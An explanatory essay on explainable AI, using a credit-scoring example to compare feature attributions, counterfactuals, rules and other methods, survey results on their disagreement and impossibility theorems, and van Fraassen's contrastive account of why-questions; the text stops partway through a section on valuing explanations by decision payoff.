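# Choosing explanations of AI systems by model, task and user, and the case for evaluative AI

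## What is an explanation of an AI system, and who asks for one?

An explanation of an AI system is information about why the system gave a particular output, or about how it behaves in general. People ask for explanations because they cannot read most machine-learning models directly. A neural network turns its inputs into an output using thousands to billions of learned numbers, and a single one of those numbers means almost nothing by itself. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field that tries to provide such explanations. The US defence research agency DARPA launched a programme under that name in 2016 (*Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning*, 2020). The field's methods can return a list of scores, a past case that resembles the present one, a formula or a sentence of advice. It is unclear whether any one of them could serve everybody, because the people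 who ask want to know different things.

### One loan model, four questions

For a public contest in 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO released anonymised records of about 10,000 homeowners who had applied for a line of credit against their homes. Each record lists 23 features, such as the share of the credit limit in use and the time since the last missed payment, and whether the person fell at least 90 days behind on payments within the first two years. In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained a model on these records. The model estimates a 95.2% risk of default for one demonstration applicant. Suppose a bank turns that applicant down.

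The applicant wants to know why the lender refused, and usually what to do about it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) lists three purposes for an explanation: understanding the decision, contesting it, and altering the next one. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, US lenders must already state the principal reasons for a refusal, and these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023). From January 2027, banks in Colorado will also have to show customers all the data that an AI system used to refuse them and give them a way to correct mistakes, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). A full list of the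 data helps an applicant contest a refusal, since one of the entries may be wrong. It helps much less with altering the next decision, because a list of 23 numbers does not show which ones mattered.

The loan officer must decide whether to follow the model's recommendation on this one application. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) suggests that an officer could gain confidence in a recommendation from seeing similar past applicants who got the same answer. The officer may also know something that none of the 23 features captures, such as that a hospital stay caused the missed payments, and would then want to know how heavily the model weighed those payments.

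The developer wants to know where the model goes wrong. A model can score well by relying on an accidental pattern in its data. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, describe a classifier that identifies horse pictures by a copyright watermark that many of them carry. A credit model could rely on a similar accident, and its score on past records would not reveal it.

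The auditor cares about how the model behaves across all applicants and whether it complies with the law, so the auditor's question changes when the law does. In April 2026 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule that removes the "effects test" from Regulation B, as National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* reports. Under the old text, a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking criterion that disproportionately harmed a protected group, whatever the lender's intention. An auditor now has to ask whether a feature stands in for race or sex and whether somebody chose it for that purpose. Statistics on who was refused could do much to answer the old question, but they cannot settle the new one. I doubt that any explanation of the model alone could, since the question is partly about what the people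 who built it intended.

These interests can also conflict. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, note that a lender may worry about applicants gaming a system they understand too well. Chen and colleagues reply that in a properly built score, whatever raises the score should also lower the risk. That seems right for paying bills on time, but it is less convincing for features that only correlate with reliability, because people can change those without becoming more reliable.

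### The main families of method

Seven families cover most of what the four people could receive.

- A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to an output. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple model to the complex one's behaviour around a single case and reads the scores off that. SHAP, its best-known rival, averages how far the output moves when a feature joins different combinations of the others. An invented example: *credit in use, +0.21; recent missed payment, +0.14; age of oldest account, −0.05*.

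- A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input, usually a small one, that would have changed the output. An invented example: *with 40% of your credit limit in use instead of 78%, you would have got the loan*. It makes no attempt to describe the model's internal logic.

- Similar examples are past cases that resemble the present one. In a case that Chen and colleagues show, their tool lists five past applicants whom the model also rated as bad risks. Four of them did fall behind. The fifth line reads, in effect: *case 1479, average account age 36 months, predicted bad, turned out good*.

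- A rule pairs a condition with an output. One from the same tool: *all 700 people with an external risk estimate of 63 or less and at least 73% of their credit limit in use get a "high risk" prediction*. (The external risk estimate is a summary rating from an outside source, where higher is better.)

- An inherently interpretable model is simple enough that its own structure shows how it reaches an output. Chen and colleagues' model adds points for every threshold that an applicant falls below, so an applicant with an external risk estimate of 33 gets *0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768 − 1.094 = 1.799 points*. The points for related features combine into ten sub-scores, each a small risk estimate of its own, and a weighted sum of the ten gives the final risk.

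- Analysis of a network's internals looks at the parts that do the computing. Sparse autoencoders break the network's internal activity into features that people can try to name, and circuit tracing follows how activity in one part feeds the next. An invented example: *internal feature 4112 responds to recent missed payments, and switching it off lowers the predicted risk*.

- A language model can write an explanation as ordinary text. An invented example: *we declined the application mainly because you are using most of your available credit*. Arya and colleagues include a forerunner in their software toolkit, a system that learns from reasons written by experts such as past loan officers and returns a reason with each new decision. Fluent text of this kind may or may not match what the model computed.

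The families differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, and a global explanation covers the behaviour of the whole model. Applicants and loan officers mostly need local explanations, while developers and auditors mostly need global ones. A set of local explanations does not necessarily explain the whole model. Chen and colleagues describe a credit-score user who receives one message praising low credit usage and another warning about having fewer than five open accounts. They call the messages seemingly contradictory, though both could be true of the same model. The user would need to see the whole formula to understand the trade-off between the two factors. The 700-person rule is partly local and partly global, because the tool builds it for one applicant but checks it against every record to ensure that nobody who meets the condition got the opposite prediction.

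Explanations also differ in the access they need. An inherently interpretable model is its own explanation. Everything else on the list is usually post-hoc, meaning that it is computed afterwards for a model that people cannot read directly. Some post-hoc methods need only the model's inputs and outputs, including LIME, the main version of SHAP and the algorithm that finds the rules. Others need the model's internals, including circuit tracing and attribution methods that use gradients, which measure how sensitive an output is to each input. Access can therefore limit the choice of method, whatever people prefer. An outside auditor, or a bank that rents a model from a vendor, may only be able to send in applications and read the scores. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) sort methods along these lines. They assign circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders to developers,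 and counterfactuals to the people who use a model's outputs, check them or are affected by them.

On the FICO records, lenders could have used an interpretable model without losing accuracy. Chen and colleagues' model classified 73.8% of held-out cases correctly, against 73.2% for the best black-box model they tried. But the records are a single table with 23 meaningful columns, so the result is only weak evidence of how interpretable models would perform on images or free text.

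### Faithful, understandable, useful

An explanation can succeed in one way and fail in another. Faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model does, whether or not it convinces anyone. Arya and colleagues' toolkit includes a test of it for feature attributions. The test replaces the most important feature with a neutral value, records the model's new probability for its original answer, restores the feature, and repeats this for the next one down. With θ for the list of attribution scores, p for the list of recorded probabilities and ρ for the correlation between them, the measure is

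φ = −ρ(θ, p).

A high φ means that removing the features with high scores lowered the model's confidence most, as it should. The user has to supply the neutral value, which is easy for a greyscale image (a blank pixel) but much harder for a credit history. No people take part in the test.

Understanding is about whether a person who has the explanation can predict what the model will do. Even a faithful attribution can fall short of this. Longo and colleagues describe a heat map that highlights the teeth in a photograph that a model has labelled "young adult". The map shows where the model found its evidence, but not whether the model used the whiteness of the teeth or the smile.

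A bank or a hospital presumably cares most about the last aim, better decisions, which does not follow from the other two. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 1,250 people online to estimate the prices of New York apartments. Most had help from a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. Some of them saw the whole formula, which is about as faithful as an explanation gets, and others saw only the model's prediction. The model used either two features or eight, but its predictions were the same in every group.

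Seeing the two-feature formula helped people understand the model, as they were clearly better at guessing what it would predict. But on ten ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model as a black box. For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model's prediction was far too high because it adds $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this prediction less than people who could not (p = 0.003). The same thing happened with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth.

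I would not conclude from this that showing people the formula is harmful in general. The participants were lay people on a flat fee, and the researchers had made up the three-bathroom apartment, so it had no true price. In a later experiment they added a note pointing out the odd layout, and the gap between the groups nearly disappeared. The researchers suspect information overload, with people too busy with the coefficients to notice the third bathroom. Still, decisions did not improve even though the explanation was faithful and people understood its short form.

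The experiment also shows the two ways of misusing a model. Over-reliance is following its output when it is wrong, as people did when they stayed close to the inflated price. Under-reliance is departing from its output when it is right. Participants came close to this with the ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than they were and they would have done better on average by copying its output than by adjusting it. An explanation that only makes people trust a model more will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance, so how often people agree with the model cannot show whether the explanation helped. One response to this problem is evaluative AI, a 2023 proposal by Tim Miller to give people evidence for and against their options instead of a recommendation.

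### The thesis and its early statements

The thesis to test is that the right explanation depends on the model, the task and the user. Tomsett and colleagues credit Alexandra Kirsch with making the point about users in 2017. A year later they made it the centre of their own paper, arguing that the useful question is to whom a system is interpretable. They list six roles: those who create a system, operate it, make decisions with it, are subject to those decisions, have their data in it, or examine it. In the loan case, this list adds the past borrower whose records were used to train the model and who may want them deleted. The four questions above leave this person out.

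Arya and colleagues made the broader claim in 2019 that there is "no single approach to explainable AI that always works best". They built a decision tree for choosing a type of method based on what a person needs. In their hypothetical bank, a loan officer sees similar past applicants, a refused customer learns which features would have to change for the loan to be approved, and an executive gets a simpler model that approximates the real one.

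*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) objects that sorting users by role is too crude, because it treats roles as fixed and confuses what people know with what they need. An auditor with little training in machine learning, for example, may want the same case-by-case detail as a developer. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini studied practitioners in industry and found that the people who build, test and use a model negotiate among themselves what makes it interpretable. Both papers would refine the thesis, but neither gives a reason to expect a single best method.

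The thesis has a weak and a strong form, and the early papers mostly support the weak one, which is that different people ask different questions. Even a single loan application makes this hard to deny. The strong form is that matching the explanation to the model, the task and the user leads to measurably better decisions than giving everyone the same good explanation. Tomsett and colleagues and Arya and colleagues argue for their schemes from scenarios, which cannot establish the strong form. That requires experiments, and the apartment study suggests that the results may not be what the designers expect.

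## Can one explanation method be best for every model?

Whether one explanation method could suit every model is partly a mathematical question, and the difficulty appears even in a model with two features.

### One refusal and four answers

Suppose a lender refuses a loan if the applicant has high debt or a short credit history. Let D = 1 for high debt, H = 1 for a short history and f(D,H) = 1 for a refusal. Then f(0,0) = 0, and f = 1 in the other three cases. Why does the lender refuse an applicant who has both problems?

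Occlusion, one of the simplest attribution methods, replaces one feature at a time with a reference value and records how far the output moves. With low debt and a long history as the reference, the score for debt is

f(1,1) − f(0,1) = 1 − 1 = 0,

and the score for history is 0 by the same sum. Removing either problem alone changes nothing.

The Shapley value, which SHAP computes or approximates, comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Start from the reference applicant, switch the features to the real applicant's values one at a time, credit each feature with the change it makes, and average over every possible order. Two features have two orders. If debt goes first, it moves the output from 0 to 1. If it goes second, the refusal is already there and debt adds nothing. So debt scores

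½[f(1,0) − f(0,0)] + ½[f(1,1) − f(0,1)] = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5,

and so does history.

One can also score each feature by what it does alone, which gives f(1,0) − f(0,0) = 1 for debt and f(0,1) − f(0,0) = 1 for history. In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) call this the pure effect. They class the Shapley value as a partial effect and occlusion as the full effect, because occlusion measures a feature with all the others present. A counterfactual search finds refusals at f(0,1) and f(1,0) and an approval only at f(0,0), so both features must change to get an approval.

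Each answer is right for a different question. An applicant who thinks the bank has recorded her debt wrongly wants to know if correcting that entry alone would get her the loan. It would not, so the correct score for debt is 0. If she asks whether her debt alone would have been enough for a refusal, the correct score is 1. An analyst who needs scores that add up to the gap between this applicant and the reference needs 0.5 and 0.5, since the other two pairs add up to 0 and 2. If the applicant wants to apply again next year, the counterfactual shows that she would need both low debt and a longer credit history to get the loan. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) separates two of these questions with measures of necessity (how often changing a feature alone changes the output) and sufficiency (whether the output stays the same when that feature is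 fixed and the rest vary). High debt is fully sufficient for this refusal but not at all necessary, and no single importance score can express both.

The 0.5 also depends on the reference. Suppose the reference is instead the whole pool of applicants, where half have high debt, half have a short history, and the two are independent. The lender refuses 75% of that pool. Learning either fact about our applicant raises the chance of refusal to 100%, and each feature now scores 0.125, although the model and the applicant haven't changed. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally shift the scores.

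### How often methods disagree on real models

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees said explanations disagreed when the top features, their order or their signs differed. Almost nobody compared the raw scores, because LIME and SHAP report different quantities.

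The researchers then ran six attribution methods on models for tables, text and images. One of their measures, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, has seven features, and the researchers used k = 5. Two lists of five out of seven features must share at least three, so the measure cannot fall below 0.6, and two random lists would average 0.71. The fairly high scores on this measure are therefore weak evidence that the methods agree. Rank correlation over all seven features is more informative. For a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations on multiple defendants, meaning they ordered the features in roughly opposite ways.

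For a news classifier with words as features, most pairs of explanation methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored whole regions or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP (the main version of SHAP) scored regions and had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which both rely on gradients, scored pixels and had a correlation of 0.001. Disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. It was also stronger on a credit dataset with 20 features than on COMPAS, which has seven, probably in part because more features give methods more ways to differ.

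In a second study, on how practitioners resolve such disagreements, 25 people from universities and companies each saw five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and said which they would rely on. When they saw a disagreement, they picked KernelSHAP 66.7% of the times it was offered and Gradient × Input 7.0%. About a third of their reasons were general beliefs about a method, such as its theory or how recent the paper was. Another third were that an explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is worrying because a faithful explanation of a faulty model should look wrong.

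The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no idea how to resolve disagreements. That is 12 of the 14 participants who said they had met the problem in their own work. The sample is too small to show reliably how common each habit was, but it is decent evidence that no standard practice existed in early 2022. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This may give people more consistent explanations, but it changes the model, and two methods that agree can still both miss what the user wanted to know.

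### Attributions as local approximations

The pattern of disagreement was not random. Plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input with Integrated Gradients, while pairs drawn from across the two groups clashed. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, have a theory that accounts for this. They show that eight popular methods all do the same thing. Each takes a case x₀, perturbs it with random noise ξ, and fits a simple model g to the complex model f on the perturbed cases:

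g* = the g in G that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) over the noise.

Here G is the set of allowed simple models, which in practice are linear, and the loss ℓ measures how far g is from f. The attribution scores are the weights of g*. The methods differ only in their loss and in their neighbourhood, which is the set of perturbed cases that count.

| Method | Neighbourhood | What g has to match |
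|---|---|---|
| C-LIME (a variant of LIME) | the case plus Gaussian noise | outputs |
| SmoothGrad | the case plus Gaussian noise | gradients |
| Plain gradient | the same, with the noise shrinking to zero | gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | the case scaled by a random factor from 0 to 1 | gradients |
| Gradient × Input | the case scaled by a factor close to 1 | gradients |
| LIME | features on or off, with exponential weights | outputs |
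| KernelSHAP | features on or off, with Shapley weights | outputs |
| Occlusion | one feature singled out at a time | outputs |

For the loan rule, each method's scores can be read as weights in a linear formula for refusal. Occlusion's scores of 0 and 0 fit a formula that always gives 1, which is right for our applicant and for anyone who differs from her in one feature, but wrong for the applicant with neither problem. The pure effects give D + H, which is right for everyone except our applicant, for whom it gives 2. The Shapley scores give 0.5D + 0.5H, which is right when both problems are present or both absent and off by 0.5 otherwise. No linear formula is right for all four kinds of applicant, and the best one, 0.25 + 0.5D + 0.5H, is off by 0.25 for each.

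The no-free-lunch theorem generalises this. Let d be the lowest worst-case error that any simple model in G achieves over all possible inputs (0.25 for the loan rule, if the loss is the absolute gap). If an explanation is accurate to within some small ε in its own neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least d. This is because the explanation is itself a model in G, so its error must be d or more on some input, and the other neighbourhood can be any that contains that input.

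The theorem assumes very little about f, the loss or the first neighbourhood, but it establishes less than its name suggests. There is still a best explanation once somebody fixes the neighbourhood and the loss, so the theorem does not make all methods equally good. It is trivial if the model is itself linear, because d is then 0, and weak if d is small. The neighbourhood where a method does badly may also consist of inputs that nobody will ever see. The framework leaves out other popular attribution methods, such as Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT, and the families of methods that do not produce scores.

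The experiments suggest that the problem is nevertheless practical. Han and colleagues explained a network that predicts national life expectancy, then disturbed the features that each method had ranked lowest. If a ranking is good, disturbing these features should barely change the prediction. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best when the features were set to zero, but plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best when Gaussian noise was added instead. The best method therefore depended on how the features were disturbed. The faithfulness measure φ from the toolkit of Arya and colleagues replaces features with a neutral value, which should favour the first group of methods.

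They recommend choosing by type of data, with additive-noise methods for continuous features and on-or-off methods for binary ones. They recommend none of the eight methods for other discrete features. Credit records mix all of these types, since a balance is continuous and the number of missed payments is a count, so a lender cannot choose a method from this advice alone.

### When attributions are no better than guessing

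Another result is more damaging to the popular methods. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that are both complete and linear, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients are. Designers usually present these properties as strengths. A method is complete if its scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the reference cases. It is linear if, whenever the model is a plain sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

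The user in this framework wants to know what the model would do if one feature changed a little. Would the predicted risk rise or fall? The user sees only the attribution and must decide between two hypotheses. Specificity is the chance of keeping the first when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true, both for the least favourable model. The theorem is

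specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which is what a coin achieves.

Two invented models, each with one feature, show why. Suppose an applicant uses 50% of her credit limit, and the reference is 0%. Model A gives a risk of 0.2 at the reference and 0.6 at 50%, where the risk is still rising. Model B gives the same two risks, but its risk peaks before 50% and is falling there. Completeness requires the same attribution, 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, in both cases. Using slightly less credit would lower her risk under model A but raise it under model B, and nobody can tell from the 0.4 which model applies.

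The full proof does this for any number of features. One can fix the model's behaviour close to x in any way, then change the model further away, where the reference cases lie, until the attribution equals any chosen number. A model that rises near x and one that falls near x can therefore have the same attribution.

The construction requires some reference cases to lie outside the small interval around x, which nearly always holds. It also requires the class of possible models to be rich enough to contain the bent ones, which is true of neural networks of moderate size but not of linear models. The theorem also applies only to features that vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, so it doesn't cover the loan rule, which has two yes-or-no features.

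This is a worst-case result, and real networks might be less extreme than the ones in the proof. To check, the researchers trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and explained 20 test cases per network. They used the explanations to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks. No method did well on images, though the features there were single pixels, and few people need to know the effect of one pixel.

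SHAP can still be right about the quantity it defines, but people should not read a SHAP score as a prediction of what happens when a feature changes. An applicant planning her next move would naturally read it that way. The theorem does not cover every attribution method. Plain gradients, for example, provably detect sensitivity when the change is small enough.

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues offer is to change the feature and run the model again. If L limits how steeply the output can move, then n random trials within a distance δ will detect an effect of size ε with probability

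1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, a 5% change in the feature and an effect of 1%, five trials are enough to reach 92%. But for ten features that may act jointly, the researchers estimate that roughly 20,000 trials are needed, and this number grows exponentially with the number of features. Direct queries therefore work well for narrow questions but are impractical for exploring a whole model.

Later work has mostly extended these results. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attribution fails even for very simple functions if the features are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) finds that the answer depends on the class of model. The gradient at one point gives information about the labels elsewhere if the model belongs to a class of functions with smooth and bounded gradients, but not if it can be a polynomial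 of any degree, because some polynomial fits that gradient along with any finite pattern of labels.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint from May, argues that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because equally accurate models can rely on different features. If a lender retrained a model, "credit in use" and "number of cards near the limit" could swap places in the ranking with no change in accuracy. A computer has checked the preprint's proof. This check guards against errors in the deduction, but it cannot show that the assumptions fit a given lender's models.

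### Are some methods simply wrong?

When two methods disagree, sometimes at least one has made a mistake. For example, two programs that estimate the same Shapley value should agree, and if they do not, one of them probably used too few samples. But sampling error explains little of the disagreement Krishna and colleagues found, because they increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing, and on COMPAS they computed Shapley values exactly.

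Other methods have design faults that are a problem whatever question is being asked. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out that guided backpropagation, an early method for images, discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. It can therefore miss the inputs that count against an output.

The same paper also treats the loan example as an error. Its first illustration is a small network in which either of two inputs is enough, and it describes the zeros from occlusion and gradients as a failure. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) likewise says that two features should get equal credit if each is sufficient. Both papers are right if a reader takes 0 to mean "irrelevant". But 0 is also the correct answer for the applicant who wants to know if fixing one entry would help, and 0.5 would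 mislead her. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a similar case with a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. The output rises by 0.993 as the input goes from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 1 is only 0.034. That gradient accurately describes the effect of the next small step, but it can't show how the output got so high.

Shapley values have a similar problem. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, showed that the versions in use give very different results, and that some credit features the model never reads. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a linear model that gives one feature a weight of zero. The version of Shapley values that respects correlations still scores this feature as highly as a correlated one that the model does use. This version would mislead an auditor checking whether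 a model reads an applicant's age, but it might help one looking for features that stand in for age. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) argues that Shapley scores can even rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. It counts a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that explains the prediction.

So the objection holds for faulty software, for methods that discard part of the signal, and for any method that people present as answering a question it does not address. But it does not explain disagreement in general. Herbinger and colleagues trace disagreement between attributions of the same kind to how methods handle interactions and dependence between features. The methods agree when the features neither interact nor depend on each other.

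Their tool looks for such regions by splitting the data. If it splits the loan applicants by credit history, every method scores debt 0 for people with a short history, who face refusal anyway, and 1 for people with a long one. Some ambiguity remains. This split puts our applicant in the "short history" group, where debt scores 0, but a split by debt would have put her in the "high debt" group, where history scores 0. Whoever chooses the split can therefore choose which problem looks decisive. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) warns that a malicious practitioner could use this kind of freedom to defend unfair decisions.

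### What the type of model allows

The model often rules out most explanation methods. Tables are the easiest case. With seven features, an exact Shapley computation covers 2⁷ = 128 combinations. The 23 features of the FICO loan records produce about 8.4 million, so software samples them. Models built from decision trees, which are common for tables, have no gradients, so Krishna and colleagues could run only LIME and KernelSHAP on theirs. Post-hoc explanations are also easiest to avoid with tables, as Cynthia Rudin urges for high-stakes decisions, because a readable model may be just as accurate.

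Image networks have gradients but far too many inputs for exact Shapley values, which *AttributionLab* (2023) notes are almost impossible to compute for large images. In practice, software hides groups of pixels together instead. Someone has to choose the groups, and that choice may greatly affect the result. The gap between 0.90 and 0.001 above suggests this, although the two figures also come from different methods. Some tools work only for one network design. Grad-CAM, for instance, needs the layers of a convolutional network, the classic type for images.

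Language models are even harder to explain. Their input is a sequence of words or word fragments, and adding a little Gaussian noise to a word does not produce another word. Many people can also use these models only through a vendor, so they cannot compute gradients or trace circuits. Even with full access, the resources required can be an obstacle. Dhar and colleagues report that LIME and KernelSHAP often need hundreds of queries per explanation, and that methods for studying a network's internals may need dedicated computing infrastructure.

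A language model can also write out its reasons, which takes little effort and requires no access to the model's internals. It may give them before or after its answer, or as a chain of thought, where it works through intermediate steps in text. This text is also an output of the network, and although training may make it sound sensible, nothing guarantees that it describes the computation behind the answer. Dhar and colleagues (2025), drawing on earlier research, warn that such explanations can include invented content, simplify, and emphasise some factors over others. They single out loan refusals as a case where polished wording could undermine accountability. Their paper presents a design framework, not an experiment, so it supports the warning but doesn't show how often these problems occur.

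Suppose a language model reads our applicant's file, refuses the loan and writes that her debt is too high. A sentence written after the answer cannot have influenced it. Reasoning written before the answer could have, and one can check by editing it. If the model still refuses when the text now calls her debt low, the refusal probably did not depend on that step. One can also change the file instead. If a different first name turns the refusal into an approval, and the written reasons never mention the name, they omit a factor that affected the decision. This test uses repeated queries, as with attributions, and an outside auditor can run it just by sending in files. It also has the same limit, since a model that passes the test for names may fail it for postcodes, so each suspected factor needs its own set of queries.

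## How does the right explanation depend on the task?

Four methods gave different answers about the same refused loan, and each answer was right for a different question. To choose between them, one has to specify what the person is asking. Philosophers of science have a theory of this that applies fairly well to AI.

### Why this rather than that?

An explanation is an answer to a why-question, according to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, a chapter of his book *The Scientific Image*. The wording of such a question does not settle what it asks. Someone who wonders why Adam ate the apple may mean "rather than the pear", and the answer is that Eve offered him an apple. Or they may mean "rather than refuse it", which calls for his motives. Van Fraassen therefore defines a why-question by three things:

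Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩.

P is the topic, the fact to explain. X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes P. R is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of reason counts. Someone who asks "Why does the blood circulate?" may want a mechanism (the heart pumps it) or a function (it brings oxygen to the tissues). An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". It is true only if P and A are true and every other member of X is false.

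A hypothetical lender uses a model that approves everyone with low debt. Among people with high debt, it refuses those who have recently missed a payment and refers the rest to a loan officer. One applicant has high debt and a recent missed payment, so the model refuses them.

The explanation for the model's refusal depends on which other outcome it is compared with. If her debt had been low, the model would have approved the loan whether or not she had missed a payment. With the same debt but no missed payment, it would have referred her case to an officer. Her debt therefore explains why she was refused rather than approved, and the missed payment explains why she was refused rather than referred.

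SHAP scores for the refusal don't show this. With low debt and no missed payment as the reference, each problem scores 0.5, because the calculation contrasts refusal with everything else and so treats approval and referral as a single outcome. If the applicant wants to know why the bank cares about missed payments at all, R changes, because she is asking for the bank's reasons, which may not be in the model.

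The main objection to the theory is that it lets almost anything count as an explanation. "Because" means only that A stands in the relation R to the topic and its alternatives, and R could apparently be any relation. If the lender and the applicant both treated birthdays as relevant, "because you were born on a Tuesday" would be an answer. Salmon and Kitcher (1997), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, present a dilemma in which the theory must either accept any relation or constrain R, which brings back the traditional problems of explanation because somebody has to say which relations are acceptable.

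Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, replies that the objection misunderstands the role of context. Van Fraassen also has a separate account of what makes an answer good. A good answer should, among other things, be likely to be true and favour the topic over the alternatives. The Tuesday answer fails the second requirement, because a Tuesday birthday does not make refusal any more likely than approval. But van Fraassen admits he is less confident in this part of the theory. Context also determines which background knowledge can be used to judge an answer, so the objection still has some force.

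The problem is smaller for AI models, because we can query a model repeatedly to test whether a birthday affects its output. An explanation of why the model refused somebody has to name something the output depended on, whatever the people involved find relevant. This rules out the Tuesday answer, but the choice between the debt and the missed payment still depends on the contrast.

### From tasks to questions

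In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) studied which questions come up in practice by interviewing 20 designers and other practitioners who worked on AI products at IBM. They used a prepared bank of questions in nine categories. Three cover the model's training data, output and performance. The other six cover how the model works overall, why it gave this output, why it did not give another, what would happen if the input changed, how to get a different output, and how far the input could change without altering the output. The interviews produced 170 user questions, and the bank already covered 124 of them.

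Liao and colleagues also matched questions to explanation methods. Global feature scores answer "how", local feature attributions answer "why", and counterfactual explanations can answer "why not" and "how to get a different output". The table below extends this matching to five tasks.

| Task | Typical question | What might answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | How does the model work, and why did it get these cases wrong? | Global scores, extracted rules, attributions for the errors |
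| Checking one output | Why this answer rather than the next most plausible one? | Evidence that a person can check, similar cases |
| Contesting a decision | Which facts about me led to this, and what would have changed it? | Counterfactuals, the recorded data |
| Learning about the world | What causes the outcome? | Model explanations as a source of hypotheses, then new data |
| Auditing for dangerous behaviour | Is there any situation in which the model would do this? | Searches over many inputs, analysis of internals |

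Learning about the world is the task where a faithful explanation is easiest to misread. Van Fraassen tells a story about a tower whose long shadow spoils a terrace at teatime. The owner says that he made the tower 175 feet high to match the age a dead queen would have reached, and that its height explains the shadow. Now imagine a model that estimates the heights of towers from photographs and relies on their shadows. A feature attribution would correctly give the shadow a high score. But that explains why the model's output was 175 feet, and the shadow did not make the tower tall. (In the story a housemaid has another version, in which the owner chose the height so that the shadow would reach the terrace every evening. If she is right, the shadow does explain the height, but only somebody who knows about the owner's motives could tell.)

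The same confusion arises in ordinary products. A designer of a supply-chain tool told Liao and colleagues that users need to know why a delivery will be late, because the reason determines what they do next. They can do nothing about the weather, but a phone call may fix a smaller problem. An attribution instead explains why the model predicted a delay, which matches the reason for the delay only if the model happens to rely on causes.

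An audit for dangerous behaviour differs from the other tasks because the auditor has to determine whether any possible input could produce a dangerous output. Until the auditor finds one, the question stays open, even with explanations of a thousand harmless outputs. None of the nine categories quite fits this question, probably because the interviews were about products for analysis and decision support.

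The same person can also ask different questions at different times. The interviewees said that users ask about training data when they start using a system and want other explanations when it produces an abnormal result. This supports the objection to sorting users by role. The evidence comes from designers at one company describing their users, and it is relevant only to the weak form of the thesis, that people ask different questions. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, built a design process on such questions and demonstrated it on a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

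### What an explanation is worth

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose to value an explanation by the improvement in decisions that it makes possible. Their starting point is a decision problem, which consists of possible states of the world s, possible actions a, a payoff u(a, s), and the probabilities that link the states to what the decision-maker can see. Imagine an ideal agent who knows all these probabilities, sees some information V and always takes the best action. Its average payoff is

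R(V) = E[ max over a of E[u(a, s) | V] ].

An agent who sees nothing about the individual case must take the same action every time and gets a payoff of R(∅). No agent who sees only V, including a person, can average more than R(V).

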